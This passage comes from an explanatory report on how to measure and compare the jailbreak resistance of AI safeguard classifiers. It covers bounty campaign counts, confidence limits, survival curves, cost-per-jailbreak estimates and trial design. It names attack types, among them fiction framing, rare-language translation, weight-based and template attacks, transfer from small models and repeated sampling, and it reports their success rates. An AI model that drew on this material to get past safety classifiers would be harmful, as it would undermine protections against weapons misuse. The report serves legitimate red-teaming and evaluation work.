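Kaur therefore recommends testing the same search procedure on a system that is known to be vulnerable. If the procedure rarely breaks that system, its failure to break another is little evidence that the other is secure. The first-generation design allows a rough check of this kind, because red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks of it in 695,000 queries. If the final system were just as vulnerable, the chance that all four would turn up in the first-generation campaign, which was the longer one, is 0.778^4, or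 37%. Finding no universal jailbreaks in the final campaign is therefore weak evidence that the system improved on the first generation.

Kaur also argues that an expert who sends a hundred queries, choosing each in the light of the last, has carried out one trial instead of a hundred. The choice of unit matters a great deal for the 2025 result:

- If the whole programme is one trial, the rule of three no longer applies, and the exact upper limit on the chance that a similar programme would find a universal jailbreak is 95%.
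- If each of the 183 active participants is a trial, at most 1.6% of similar people would find one.

The second reading seems fairer if the participants worked separately, since Kaur accepts a new attempt by a different person as an independent trial. But some of the 183 had barely used the system, and including them makes the limit look better than it should.

Analysts can instead combine the zero with earlier evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this Bayesian approach, in which the analyst states a starting belief about the rate and updates it with the data. Suppose the starting belief is equivalent to seeing one universal jailbreak in 174,000 queries, the average for the first-generation design. Adding the final campaign's zero in 198,000 gives an estimate of one in 372,000, or 0.0027 per thousand, with an upper 95% limit of 0.0081 per thousand.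 The rule of three gives a limit of 0.015 per thousand. The 0.0081 limit depends on the starting belief, so the analyst should publish that belief too. *The Role of Informative Priors* also warns against using upper limits in further calculations for the sake of caution. A developer forecasting the number of jailbreaks next year should start from the estimate and its full range of uncertainty.

### How large a campaign would need to be

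Developers can calculate in advance how many findings they need. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever its mean, as long as the count is not too small. The difference between two such square roots has a variance of about 1/2. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the expected counts *m*₁ and *m*₂ must therefore satisfy

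√*m*₁ − √*m*₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/2) ≈ 1.98.

If the new system is twice as hard to break and both systems receive the same number of queries, then *m*₂ is half of *m*₁. The equation then gives about 46 findings for the old system and 23 for the new one. Kaur's calculation for fixed test sets gives nearly the same answer. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, which would produce about 47 harmful answers from one model and 23 from the other.

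Red-teamers needed about 53,500 queries to find each vulnerability in the first-generation design. At that rate, finding 46 would take about 2.4 million queries, and testing the new system would take as many. Together, the two campaigns would use almost three times as many queries as all four in the 2026 paper combined. At the final campaign's pace of 114 queries an hour, each of the two would take more than 21,000 hours.

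Larger improvements are easier to detect. If the final system's true rate is 3.7 times lower than the first generation's, as the measured rates suggest, about 900,000 queries per system would be enough to detect the difference, with roughly 17 findings against five. The exact test would need somewhat more. With campaigns of the size that Anthropic ran, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level would detect an improvement this large only about 26% of the time.

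A developer who can't do more red-teaming could also count weaker attacks, such as those that answer more than three of the eight questions. This would produce more findings and so narrow the intervals, but a defence that stops more weak attacks may not stop more of the strong ones.

### Why the true intervals are wider

All these calculations assume that every thousand queries has the same chance of producing a vulnerability and that one finding doesn't affect the next. Red-teaming probably violates both assumptions. Akaishi and colleagues warn against dividing total events by total exposure when rates differ greatly between people or change over time.

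Skill is the most obvious problem. If a few experts find nearly everything, the result of a campaign depends heavily on whether those experts take part. Akaishi and colleagues recommend the negative binomial distribution for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows. It has an extra parameter *θ*, and the variance of each person's count is

*μ* + *μ*²/*θ*,

where *μ* is the average count per person. The smaller *θ* is, the more people differ.

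Suppose 100 red-teamers find 13 vulnerabilities, so *μ* is 0.13, and suppose *θ* is 0.05. On average, about 94 will find nothing and the other six will find about two each. The variance of the total is then 3.6 times what the Poisson model assumes, so an interval should be about 1.9 times as wide as the Poisson interval. These values are invented, but it seems plausible that six people out of 100 would find all 13 vulnerabilities.

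Related findings have a similar effect. Someone who finds one weakness may report several attacks that use it, and friends may share a technique. *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* uses a model that suits this case, in which independent events can each produce several cases. Suppose the 13 vulnerabilities in the first-generation design came from five underlying discoveries, which led to 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 reports. The estimated variance of the count is the sum of the squares, 43, whereas the simple Poisson model gives 13. An approximate 95% interval multiplies and divides the rate by

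exp(1.96 × √variance / count).

With a variance of 13, the interval is 0.011 to 0.032 per thousand queries. With a variance of 43, it is 0.007 to 0.050.

If red-teamers get better at a predictable pace, the total count can still follow a Poisson distribution, but the average rate will depend on how long the campaign lasts. If one discovery makes the next more likely, successes come in runs and the interval is too narrow. Akaishi and colleagues also point out that the estimated rate is too high if observation stops as soon as an event occurs. This could happen in a bounty programme if people leave once they have won a prize.

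Clustering by person also affects recorded attacks, such as the 7,000 exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues replayed. If the exchanges were independent, the 95% interval for the 1.4% success rate against their best probe would be about 1.1% to 1.7%. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of exchanges per person and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. If 70 people had contributed 100 exchanges each and *ρ* were 0.1, the 7,000 exchanges would carry as much information as about 640 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.5% to 2.3%. Kaur calls this a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from one group to another.

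Another remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole participants, as Sharma and colleagues did to estimate hours. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) analyses 209 software vulnerabilities from 46 code repositories. Since vulnerabilities in the same repository may be related, the study resamples whole repositories and keeps each one's cases together. A red team could similarly include all of a person's queries and findings each time it drew that person, then recalculate the rate for each resample.

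Resampling needs a reasonable number of successful participants. If one person found the final system's only vulnerability, most random samples would include that person zero to three times, giving an interval of about 0 to 0.015 per thousand queries. That upper limit is about half the exact Poisson limit of 0.028, although resampling is supposed to allow for more uncertainty. With no findings, every sample would give a rate of zero. A single finding also gives too little information to estimate *θ*, so the negative binomial model would need a value from larger campaigns. Either method might work for the first-generation design, which had 13 vulnerabilities, but both would require each participant's query and finding counts, which Cunningham and colleagues do not publish.

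## Measuring the time and money needed to find a jailbreak

A red team that finds only one jailbreak in each system can still compare the systems by the effort each jailbreak took. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this when it tests developers' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal attack that would get the system to answer requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the older system took ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked. Jailbreaking the newer one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about forty times as long. The two attacks performed about equally well, which makes the times easier to compare.

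AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so recording only whether a system could be broken would not have distinguished them. The time needed to break them does differ, but it depends heavily on what the red-teamer asks for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

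The fortyfold figure could overstate or understate how much the defences improved. The test of the older system would have taken longer than ten minutes if nobody had published the attack that broke it. But Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks as defences get better, so the newer system may have faced stronger attacks. The figure also depends on chance. If each time comes from a single search and search times follow an exponential distribution, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two systems' average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

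### Averages that leave out failed searches

Most searches in a bounty programme fail. Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers how long their successful attacks took to develop. Four attacks that answered all eight questions on the first-generation design took 27 hours on average, and the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. For the later systems, the paper gives times for attacks that answered more than five questions. The five on the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the one on the final system took 30 hours. These four figures can't be used to rank the systems, because answering all eight questions is harder than answering six.

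None of them includes the hours of people who found nothing. Suppose 100 red-teamers attack each of two systems, everyone gives up after 40 hours, and search times are exponential:

| Average time needed | Red-teamers who succeed | Average time of those who succeed | Everyone's hours divided by successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 hours | about 74 | 16 hours | 30 hours |
| 300 hours | about 12 | 20 hours | 300 hours |

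One system is ten times as hard to break as the other, but its successful searches take only four hours longer on average because no search could last more than 40 hours. Dividing the total hours spent, including those on failed searches, by the number of successes measures the difficulty correctly. For Anthropic's final system, this gives 1,736 hours per vulnerability, 58 times the 30 hours that the successful red-teamer reported.

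Cunningham and colleagues also describe the 30 hours as the "highest minimum vulnerability discovery time" of their four systems. But the final system had only one finding, and the expected minimum falls as the number of findings grows. If discovery times are exponentially distributed, the expected minimum of *n* findings is the average time divided by *n*.

The cascade shows how much this matters. If attacks take 33 hours on average, a single finding will take at least 30 hours about 40% of the time, but the quickest of five findings will take that long only about 1% of the time. So the final system could easily have the higher minimum time without being any harder to break.

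### Censoring and survival curves

Statisticians describe a search that ends without success as "censored". Someone who gave up after 20 hours would have needed more than 20 hours, but nobody knows how many more. Leaving that person out makes the defence look weaker, and counting 20 hours as their discovery time would understate the time they needed.

A survival curve uses both kinds of search. It shows the share of red-teamers who would still have no jailbreak after a given time. In the standard Kaplan–Meier method, the curve drops only when someone succeeds, and the size of the drop depends on how many people are still searching at that point. Here is an invented example with six red-teamers:

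| Hours | Outcome | People searching until then | Share still without a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | finds a jailbreak | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 8 | gives up | 5 | 83% |
| 12 | finds a jailbreak | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 20 | gives up | 3 | 63% |
| 30 | finds a jailbreak | 2 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 40 | gives up | 1 | 31% |

The three successful searches took 16 hours on average. The median search time is nearly twice as long, at 30 hours, which is when the curve first drops below 50%. The curve ends at 40 hours because nobody is left to observe after that.

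The method assumes that people who give up would have done as well as those who continue. In a bounty programme, those who give up are probably the ones making the least progress, in which case the true survival curve falls more slowly than the estimated one. Even so, the estimated curve would be much more informative than an average or a minimum. Anthropic could draw one from each participant's logged hours and the time of their first success.

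### The cost of searching at random

Timm and colleagues measured effort in dollars for the leaderboard that FAR.AI launched in July 2026. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million valid combinations of known techniques. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand from techniques that tend to work. The team tested every model against the same 1,500 attacks.

Asking all 360 questions with every attack would have cost too much, so the team tested each attack in stages, separately for each model and domain:

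1. It tried the attack on eight questions and continued if at least four got harmful answers.
2. It tried 24 new questions and continued if at least half got harmful answers.
3. It ran all 72 questions in the domain and called the attack universal if it reached the 75% mark.

Few strong attacks should fail early, because one that works on 75% of questions passes the first stage 97% of the time. An attack had to be universal in only one of the five domains to count in the totals:

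| Model | Random attacks | Expert-guided attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200 |

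An attacker choosing at random would try about 16 attacks to find one that is universal on Grok, while an attacker using the expert's list would try one or two. Per attack tried, the expert's list yielded 12 times as many jailbreaks as random search on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. Timm and colleagues report roughly ten times as many, but that figure compares totals from lists of different lengths. The $58 and $278 apply only to random search, and a skilled attacker would probably pay much less for queries. None of the costs include the expert's time.

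The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. Across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93.

Both lists leave out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because repeating them across so many questions is too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks. AISI's experts, who could invent new attacks during testing, broke every system they tested, although their published results cover models only up to October 2025.

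The costs also differ by domain, partly in line with where developers have put filters. Timm and colleagues sent their questions without any jailbreak and recorded how often each company's interface rejected them before the model answered. Google's interface rejected at least 97% of the biology questions and at most 3% in any other domain. Grok's rejected more than 80% of biology questions and at most 39% elsewhere. For both Gemini and Grok, biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak. But filters on plain requests don't fully explain the differences, because OpenAI's interface rejected at most 3% of chemistry questions and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry.

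### From an average to an expected cost

The $58 is the amount the team spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The team therefore spent about $3,650 on Grok and about $5,000 on Gemini. Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, so the paper's appendix also estimates the expected cost of finding the first.

The calculation imagines an attacker who picks attacks in random order. They screen each one on eight questions and drop it if fewer than four get harmful answers. If it passes, they continue to 103 questions to confirm that it is universal, and they stop at the first attack that passes both tests. The expected cost is

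price per attempt × (8 + 95*s*) × (*V* / *W*) × *R*.

Here *s* is the average probability of passing the screen, so 8 + 95*s* is the average number of questions per attack. *V* is the number of attacks in the pool. *W* is the sum of the attacks' probabilities of passing both tests, so *V*/*W* is the average number of attacks the attacker has to try. *R* is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, the pool has 1,000 attacks, the average probability of passing the screen is 5%, *W* is 20 and *R* is 2. The attacker asks 12.75 questions per attack and tries 50 attacks, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 2, or about $64. Without the screen, it would be about $515.

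The 103 comes from a standard sample-size formula for distinguishing an attack that works on 85% of questions from one that works on 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger:

((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 103.

Under the cost formula, an attack passes if it gets at least 78 of the 103 questions answered. An attack that works on exactly 75% of questions would pass more than a third of the time, even after an adjustment that slightly lowers its score. To keep wrong acceptances to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 85 answers.

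The formula gives these costs for an attacker who screens:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological/nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

For the same cells, an attacker who skips the screen would pay between about 5 and 11 times as much.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the table has $206. The $24 is a simple average of spending per jailbreak. The average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain is $58, but the post says this amount bought an attack that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

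### What the correction for near-duplicates does

Timm and colleagues regard a model as harder to break if ten successful attacks on it are variations on one idea than if the ten have nothing in common. They therefore multiply the estimated cost by *R*, the number of successful attacks divided by the effective number of distinct ones. Ten attacks with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.8 distinct attacks, so the estimated cost is multiplied by 5.5.

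Multiplying the expected cost by *R* makes it too high for the attacker in this calculation, who picks attacks at random. If ten attacks in a pool of 1,000 work, the first pick has a 1% chance of success whether the ten are copies of each other or completely different, and the average number of picks needed is also the same. Similarity does matter for other questions, since one repair may stop all ten copies, and a success rate based on ten copies is a less certain guide to other attacks.

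The dollar figures are also hard to interpret because they are proportional to the price per attempt. A company could double its model's apparent security by doubling its prices. In the random search, Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini, but finding one for Gemini cost 4.8 times as much on average, because testing Gemini was more expensive. The number of attacks tried per success, about 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini, does not depend on price.

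The estimated cost also falls when the definition of a universal jailbreak becomes stricter, although fewer attacks then qualify. This is because a higher threshold needs a smaller confirmation test. The sample-size formula gives 142 questions at a threshold of 60% but only 25 at 90%. Much of the estimated cost therefore comes from confirming that an attack is reliable, which a real attacker might skip.

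Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions and found that the costs changed but the order of the models never did. Depending on the number of screening questions, Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300.

### The lower bound of $14,200

When no attack succeeds, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace *W* with −ln(0.05), or about 3, applying the rule of three to attacks.

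Someone who spends $*X* on random attacks without success can be 95% confident that a success costs at least $*X*/3 on average. Establishing a lower bound of $14,200 therefore requires about $42,500 of unsuccessful testing.

The Grok results show that something is wrong with the published figure. The paper gives the same bound of $14,200 for Grok in biology, but the whole random search on Grok cost only about $3,650 across all five domains. The biology result can't support a bound higher than a third of that, about $1,200.

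Timm and colleagues probably calculated one ceiling and used it everywhere. They report $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, although the four companies charge different prices, and they report it both for attackers who screen and for those who don't. If almost nothing passes the screen, skipping it should make the search about 13 times (103/8) as expensive. If the $14,200 ceiling assumes 103 questions for every attack, the ceiling for an attacker who screens should be about $1,100.

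The paper doesn't give the price per attempt used to calculate the ceiling, so outsiders can't recalculate the ceiling for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It may be roughly right if queries to these models were very expensive, or it may be more than ten times too high. If it is too high, that would also affect FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies "by over a hundredfold", since $14,200 is 245 times $58 but $1,100 is only 19 times $58. The evidence that the two models resisted these attacks better than Grok and Gemini did is much stronger, because it rests on the counts.

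Even if the bound is correct, it applies only to the average cost. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but some attackers will succeed after spending less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about 7% of attackers would succeed within their first $1,000.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. An attacker with a better way of choosing among the combinations could spend far less than the cost bound.

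### Measuring effort in computation

Prices change and differ between companies, so another option is to count the arithmetic operations that an attack requires. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose this count as a common unit for very different attacks. They add up the operations used by the target, by any second model that writes prompts, and by the model that judges the answers, counting about 2*NL* operations for a model of *N* parameters to process *L* tokens. For attacks that use the target's internal weights to calculate how to change a prompt, they also count that calculation, which takes about twice as many operations as a normal pass through the model.

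For each attack, one study plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent per request, including failed requests in both calculations. Its main summary figure is the computation at which half of the requests have succeeded, recorded as infinite if the attack doesn't reach half within ten steps. This accounts for unsuccessful searches much better than an average over successes, which leaves them out.

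They tested ten small open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of harmful requests. These results are from the larger set, which has 200 requests:

| Model | Attack that uses the model's weights | Attack that uses ready-made templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 trillion operations | 8 trillion |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 trillion | 23 trillion |
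| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | never reached half | 52 trillion |
| Tulu 3, after all training | 504 trillion | 26 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached half | 21 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 trillion | 25 trillion |

Breaking the largest Qwen2.5 model took nearly three times as much computation as breaking the smallest with templates, and 20 times as much with the weight-based attack. The two models look almost equally weak if judged by success rates alone, because after ten steps the templates succeeded on 99% of requests with the smallest model and 94% with the largest.

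Most of that twentyfold increase comes from the larger model's size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack costs about 15 times as much, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 that could reflect extra resistance. The fall in the weight-based attack's success rate, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that more training can make a model easier to attack. Tulu 3 resisted attacks best after it had learned from example answers, and two later training stages halved the computation needed to break it with templates. After extra safety training, Qwen3-4B took slightly more computation to break with templates but much less with the weight-based attack. They suggest this happened because the training used ordinary-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings that a weight-based attack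 produces. Even in the safety-trained model, the computation needed differed about fivefold between kinds of harm.

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can develop an attack on a smaller open model and then use it on the target. In one experiment, an attack developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and more computation barely helped after the first few steps. The time and money needed for such an attack include what is spent on the smaller model, and that work would never appear in the target developer's query logs.

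The method would be hard to apply to the systems on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. It also leaves out human effort. An expert who spends seven hours thinking and sends a few dozen prompts uses very little computation, so by this measure the newer system in AISI's comparison could look almost as easy to break as the older one.

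## Comparing two defences fairly

Most people who look up a robustness figure want to compare systems, such as a new classifier with an old one or one company's product with another's. Chouldechova and colleagues use an analogy with medical trials to explain when two attack success rates can be validly compared. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these percentages to estimate survival among future patients. If the trial had instead measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the estimates would describe different things, and recruiting more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

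### What two rates must have in common

An attack success rate is also an estimate. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define the quantity it estimates:

- the success criterion, which specifies the answers that count as harmful;
- the distribution of goals, which is the range of harmful requests that the test questions are meant to represent;
- the conditions, such as what attackers know, what they have access to and how many attempts they get.

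A sound comparison needs conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means the two underlying quantities are comparable, which usually requires the same criterion, goals and conditions. Measurement validity means each test measures its own quantity accurately. A test can be invalid because its grader makes mistakes or because its questions aren't harmful. A review of ten "harmful" questions about political activities from a published study found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

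A comparison can be invalid even when both systems are tested on the same questions. If a developer has trained its new system on those questions, the new system's score doesn't measure the same thing as the old system's.

### One attempt against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the original researchers asked each question eight times under each of 49 sampling settings, which control how random the model's answers are. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 answers, and the attack succeeded if that answer was harmful. For the second attack, they generated only one answer per question.

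Even an attack that has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come entirely from the number of attempts. The second attack builds its prompt in 500 steps, so a fairer test would try the prompts from 392 of those steps and count the attack as successful if any of them works.

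The team also repeated the first attack with 49 answers per question at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% for nearly all settings, but the share of questions with at least one success in 49 rose as the answers became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many questions but raised it from almost zero to slightly more on others, and even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success likely over enough attempts.

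In another test, researchers sent unmodified harmful questions to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the questions. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although it used a different grader. A developer that allows one attempt per question can't fairly compare its result with a rival's result from 50 attempts.

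### Grader errors that favour one system

Even when the underlying quantities match, a grader can make two equally robust systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems:

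| | Real successes passed | Failures wrongly passed | Measured success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

They also cite published results in which changing the grader reversed which of two real systems appeared more vulnerable. With a rule-based grader, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%. They therefore recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each system.

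### How far conclusions can move

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in their study of eight attacks, three small open-weight models and 50 harmful requests. They varied the grader, the number and arrangement of attempts, and the number of answers they sampled from the model. Averaging their results over the eight attacks gives these success rates:

| Grader | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
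| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model with written criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three graders put the models in the same order, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the grader. Attacks succeed on Vicuna about 1.9 times as often as on Llama 2 according to the first two graders, but 4.7 times as often according to the third. When a test uses only one attack, the order can also depend on the grader. An attack that presents the request as fiction succeeded more often on Vicuna than on Qwen3 according to the phrase search (78% and 72%), but less often according to the language model (32% and 50%).

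The rankings of attacks changed more. Translation into rare languages ranked first of the eight attacks with the phrase search and the trained classifier, and last with the language model. In a follow-up on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and the fiction attack on 32%. The team then let the fiction attack generate five answers instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five searches of up to five rounds each to a single search. Rewriting then succeeded on 16% of requests and fiction on 66%. The cut reduced both the number of starting points and the number of answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

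Sampling more answers raised the measured success rate even without a jailbreak. When the team sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged and sampled one answer to each, no grader found a success. With 100 answers to each request, the phrase search found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the trained classifier for 80% and the language model for 50%. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

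Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or check the language-model grader against independent labels, and they claim no statistical significance. Their models also had no separate classifier. The study is good evidence that measurement choices can reverse a conclusion, but the effects on a guarded commercial system could be larger or smaller.

### What changed between Anthropic's campaigns

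Cunningham and colleagues used the same rule for a high-risk vulnerability with all four of their systems, but the goals and conditions changed. They revised their questions and procedures before testing the two-stage cascade, and they changed the guarded model twice. As a result, no two systems differ only in their classifiers:

| Comparison | Reduction in discovery rate | Guarded model | Questions and rules |
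| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation design to exchange classifier | 2.1-fold | changed | same |
| Exchange classifier to cascade | almost none | same | changed |
| Cascade to final system | 1.7-fold | changed | same |
| First-generation design to final system | 3.7-fold | changed | changed |

Most of the changes could have moved the discovery rate in either direction:

| Change | Why the rate might rise | Why it might fall | Is the effect known? |
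| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different guarded model | A more capable model answers disguised questions better | A better-trained model refuses more | No, but the team expects it to be small |
| Four of eight questions replaced | New questions are easier | New questions are harder | No |
| Maximum bounty raised to $35,000 | Skilled people try harder | More casual participants join | No, but a rise seems more likely |
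| Free access instead of credits | People can refine attacks for longer | People send more wasteful queries | No |
| Sample questions and rubrics provided | People learn what the grader rewards | People use up queries on practice questions | Partly: the team saw better submissions |
| Higher rewards for universal attacks, lower for others | People keep improving a partial success | People don't report attacks that answer only six questions | No |

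The new questions could have had the largest effect. An attack counts only if it gets answers to at least six of the eight questions, so if three of the four new ones were nearly impossible to get answered, the count would fall almost to zero with any classifier. Questions this hard are conceivable, since only four reports in the first bounty programme included an answer to the hardest question. Cunningham and colleagues could check this by publishing how many reports included an answer to each question, or by comparing the campaigns on the four questions used in both.

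Free access could also make the defence appear to improve. If it led people to send 40% more queries for each vulnerability they found, the discovery rate would fall by 29% with no change in the defence.

The sample rubrics and the higher bounty probably made the later systems look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues write that the rubrics made red-teaming significantly more efficient. The exchange classifier and the cascade had almost identical rates, but the cascade faced better-equipped attackers, so it could be the stronger defence. It could also be the weaker one, if the new questions were harder.

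### Whether the guarded model matters

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the first-generation design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. They "do not believe this affects the comparison substantially", because the 2025 paper showed that the classifier is the main influence on a system's robustness.

The most relevant evidence comes from a test in which Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of red-team queries. Refusal training cut the queries' success rate only from about 16% to 14%, whereas adding the two classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

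This supports the claim that classifiers provided most of the protection in that system. It is weaker evidence about how Sonnet 3.7 compares with Opus 4, because the test doesn't pair the same classifier with two generations of model. The red-teamers also wrote their queries to get past the refusal training of the model they were attacking, so the test may understate how much refusal training helps against other attacks.

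The guarded model's capability affects the comparison, as does its willingness to refuse. Many attacks disguise the question or the answer, so they succeed only if the model can work through the disguise and still give a detailed answer. If Opus 4 does this better than Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier has a harder job, and the true improvement is larger than 2.1-fold. If Opus 4 refuses more, the true improvement is smaller.

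The disputed effect is also small compared with that of the classifiers. In the replay, they reduced the success rate by a factor of 28, while the two systems' discovery rates differ by a factor of only about two. The guarded model could therefore have a minor influence overall and still account for a good part of that difference. The team's reply is plausible but needs a direct test. Because the exchange classifier is a separate model, Anthropic could guard both Claude models with the same version and have red-teamers attack each combination.

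In the final system, the classifier partly depends on the model it guards. Its probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when an exchange reaches the second stage, the probe's score has a weight of 55% in the decision. Moving this defence to another model would require training a new probe, so the measured rate applies to the classifier and model together.

### Designing a head-to-head trial

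Medical researchers avoid many of these problems by assigning patients to treatments at random. A developer comparing an old classifier with a new one could assign red-teamers to the two classifiers in the same way.

The developer first tests both classifiers with the same guarded model. If the new classifier includes a probe, this must be the model the developer trained the probe for. The developer then sets the two thresholds so that both classifiers refuse the same share of harmless requests in the product's own traffic, because classifiers with equal refusal rates on a public collection may have different rates on that traffic.

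Next, the developer recruits one pool of red-teamers and randomly assigns each person to a system. Randomly assigning each query instead would let people use what they learned from one system against the other. Since a few experts may find most of the vulnerabilities, the developer should group people by experience and randomise within each group. If it assigned ten experts by coin toss, seven or more would end up on the same system about a third of the time.

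Both groups work during the same weeks, because a technique published between two campaigns would help only the later one. They get the same questions, rubrics, feedback, payments and time allowance. The developer doesn't tell them which system they are attacking, and makes the two systems' refusal messages and response times similar. The people who check the reports shouldn't know which system was attacked either. Participants must agree not to share techniques across groups, since sharing would probably make the two systems look more alike than they are.

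Random assignment also removes the need to exclude users whom the classifier rarely refuses, as Anthropic did. People who use the free access for coursework or programming should be about equally common in both groups, so the developer can count everyone it assigned.

Before the trial, the developer publishes its main measure and its plan for analysing the results, so that it can't later choose whichever measure favours the new system. Anthropic's cascade, for example, had more high-risk vulnerabilities than the exchange classifier, about the same number per query and fewer universal jailbreaks. A sensible main measure would be the number of distinct high-risk vulnerabilities per person assigned, with a written rule for duplicates. The developer fixes the number of people in advance, so neither scripts nor a strict classifier can inflate the denominator.

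After attacking both classifiers, evaluators can try each successful attack on the other one. If most attacks that broke the new classifier also break the old one, but few that broke the old one also break the new one, the new classifier has probably closed many gaps and opened few.

### What a trial would cost

Reliably detecting a halving of the vulnerability discovery rate would take about 42,000 hours of red-teaming across the two systems, assuming the discovery rates and pace of Anthropic's campaigns. The first bounty programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. At that price, the trial would cost roughly $850,000 in payments. If all of the roughly 69 expected vulnerabilities earned the current maximum of $35,000, payments would total about $2.4 million.

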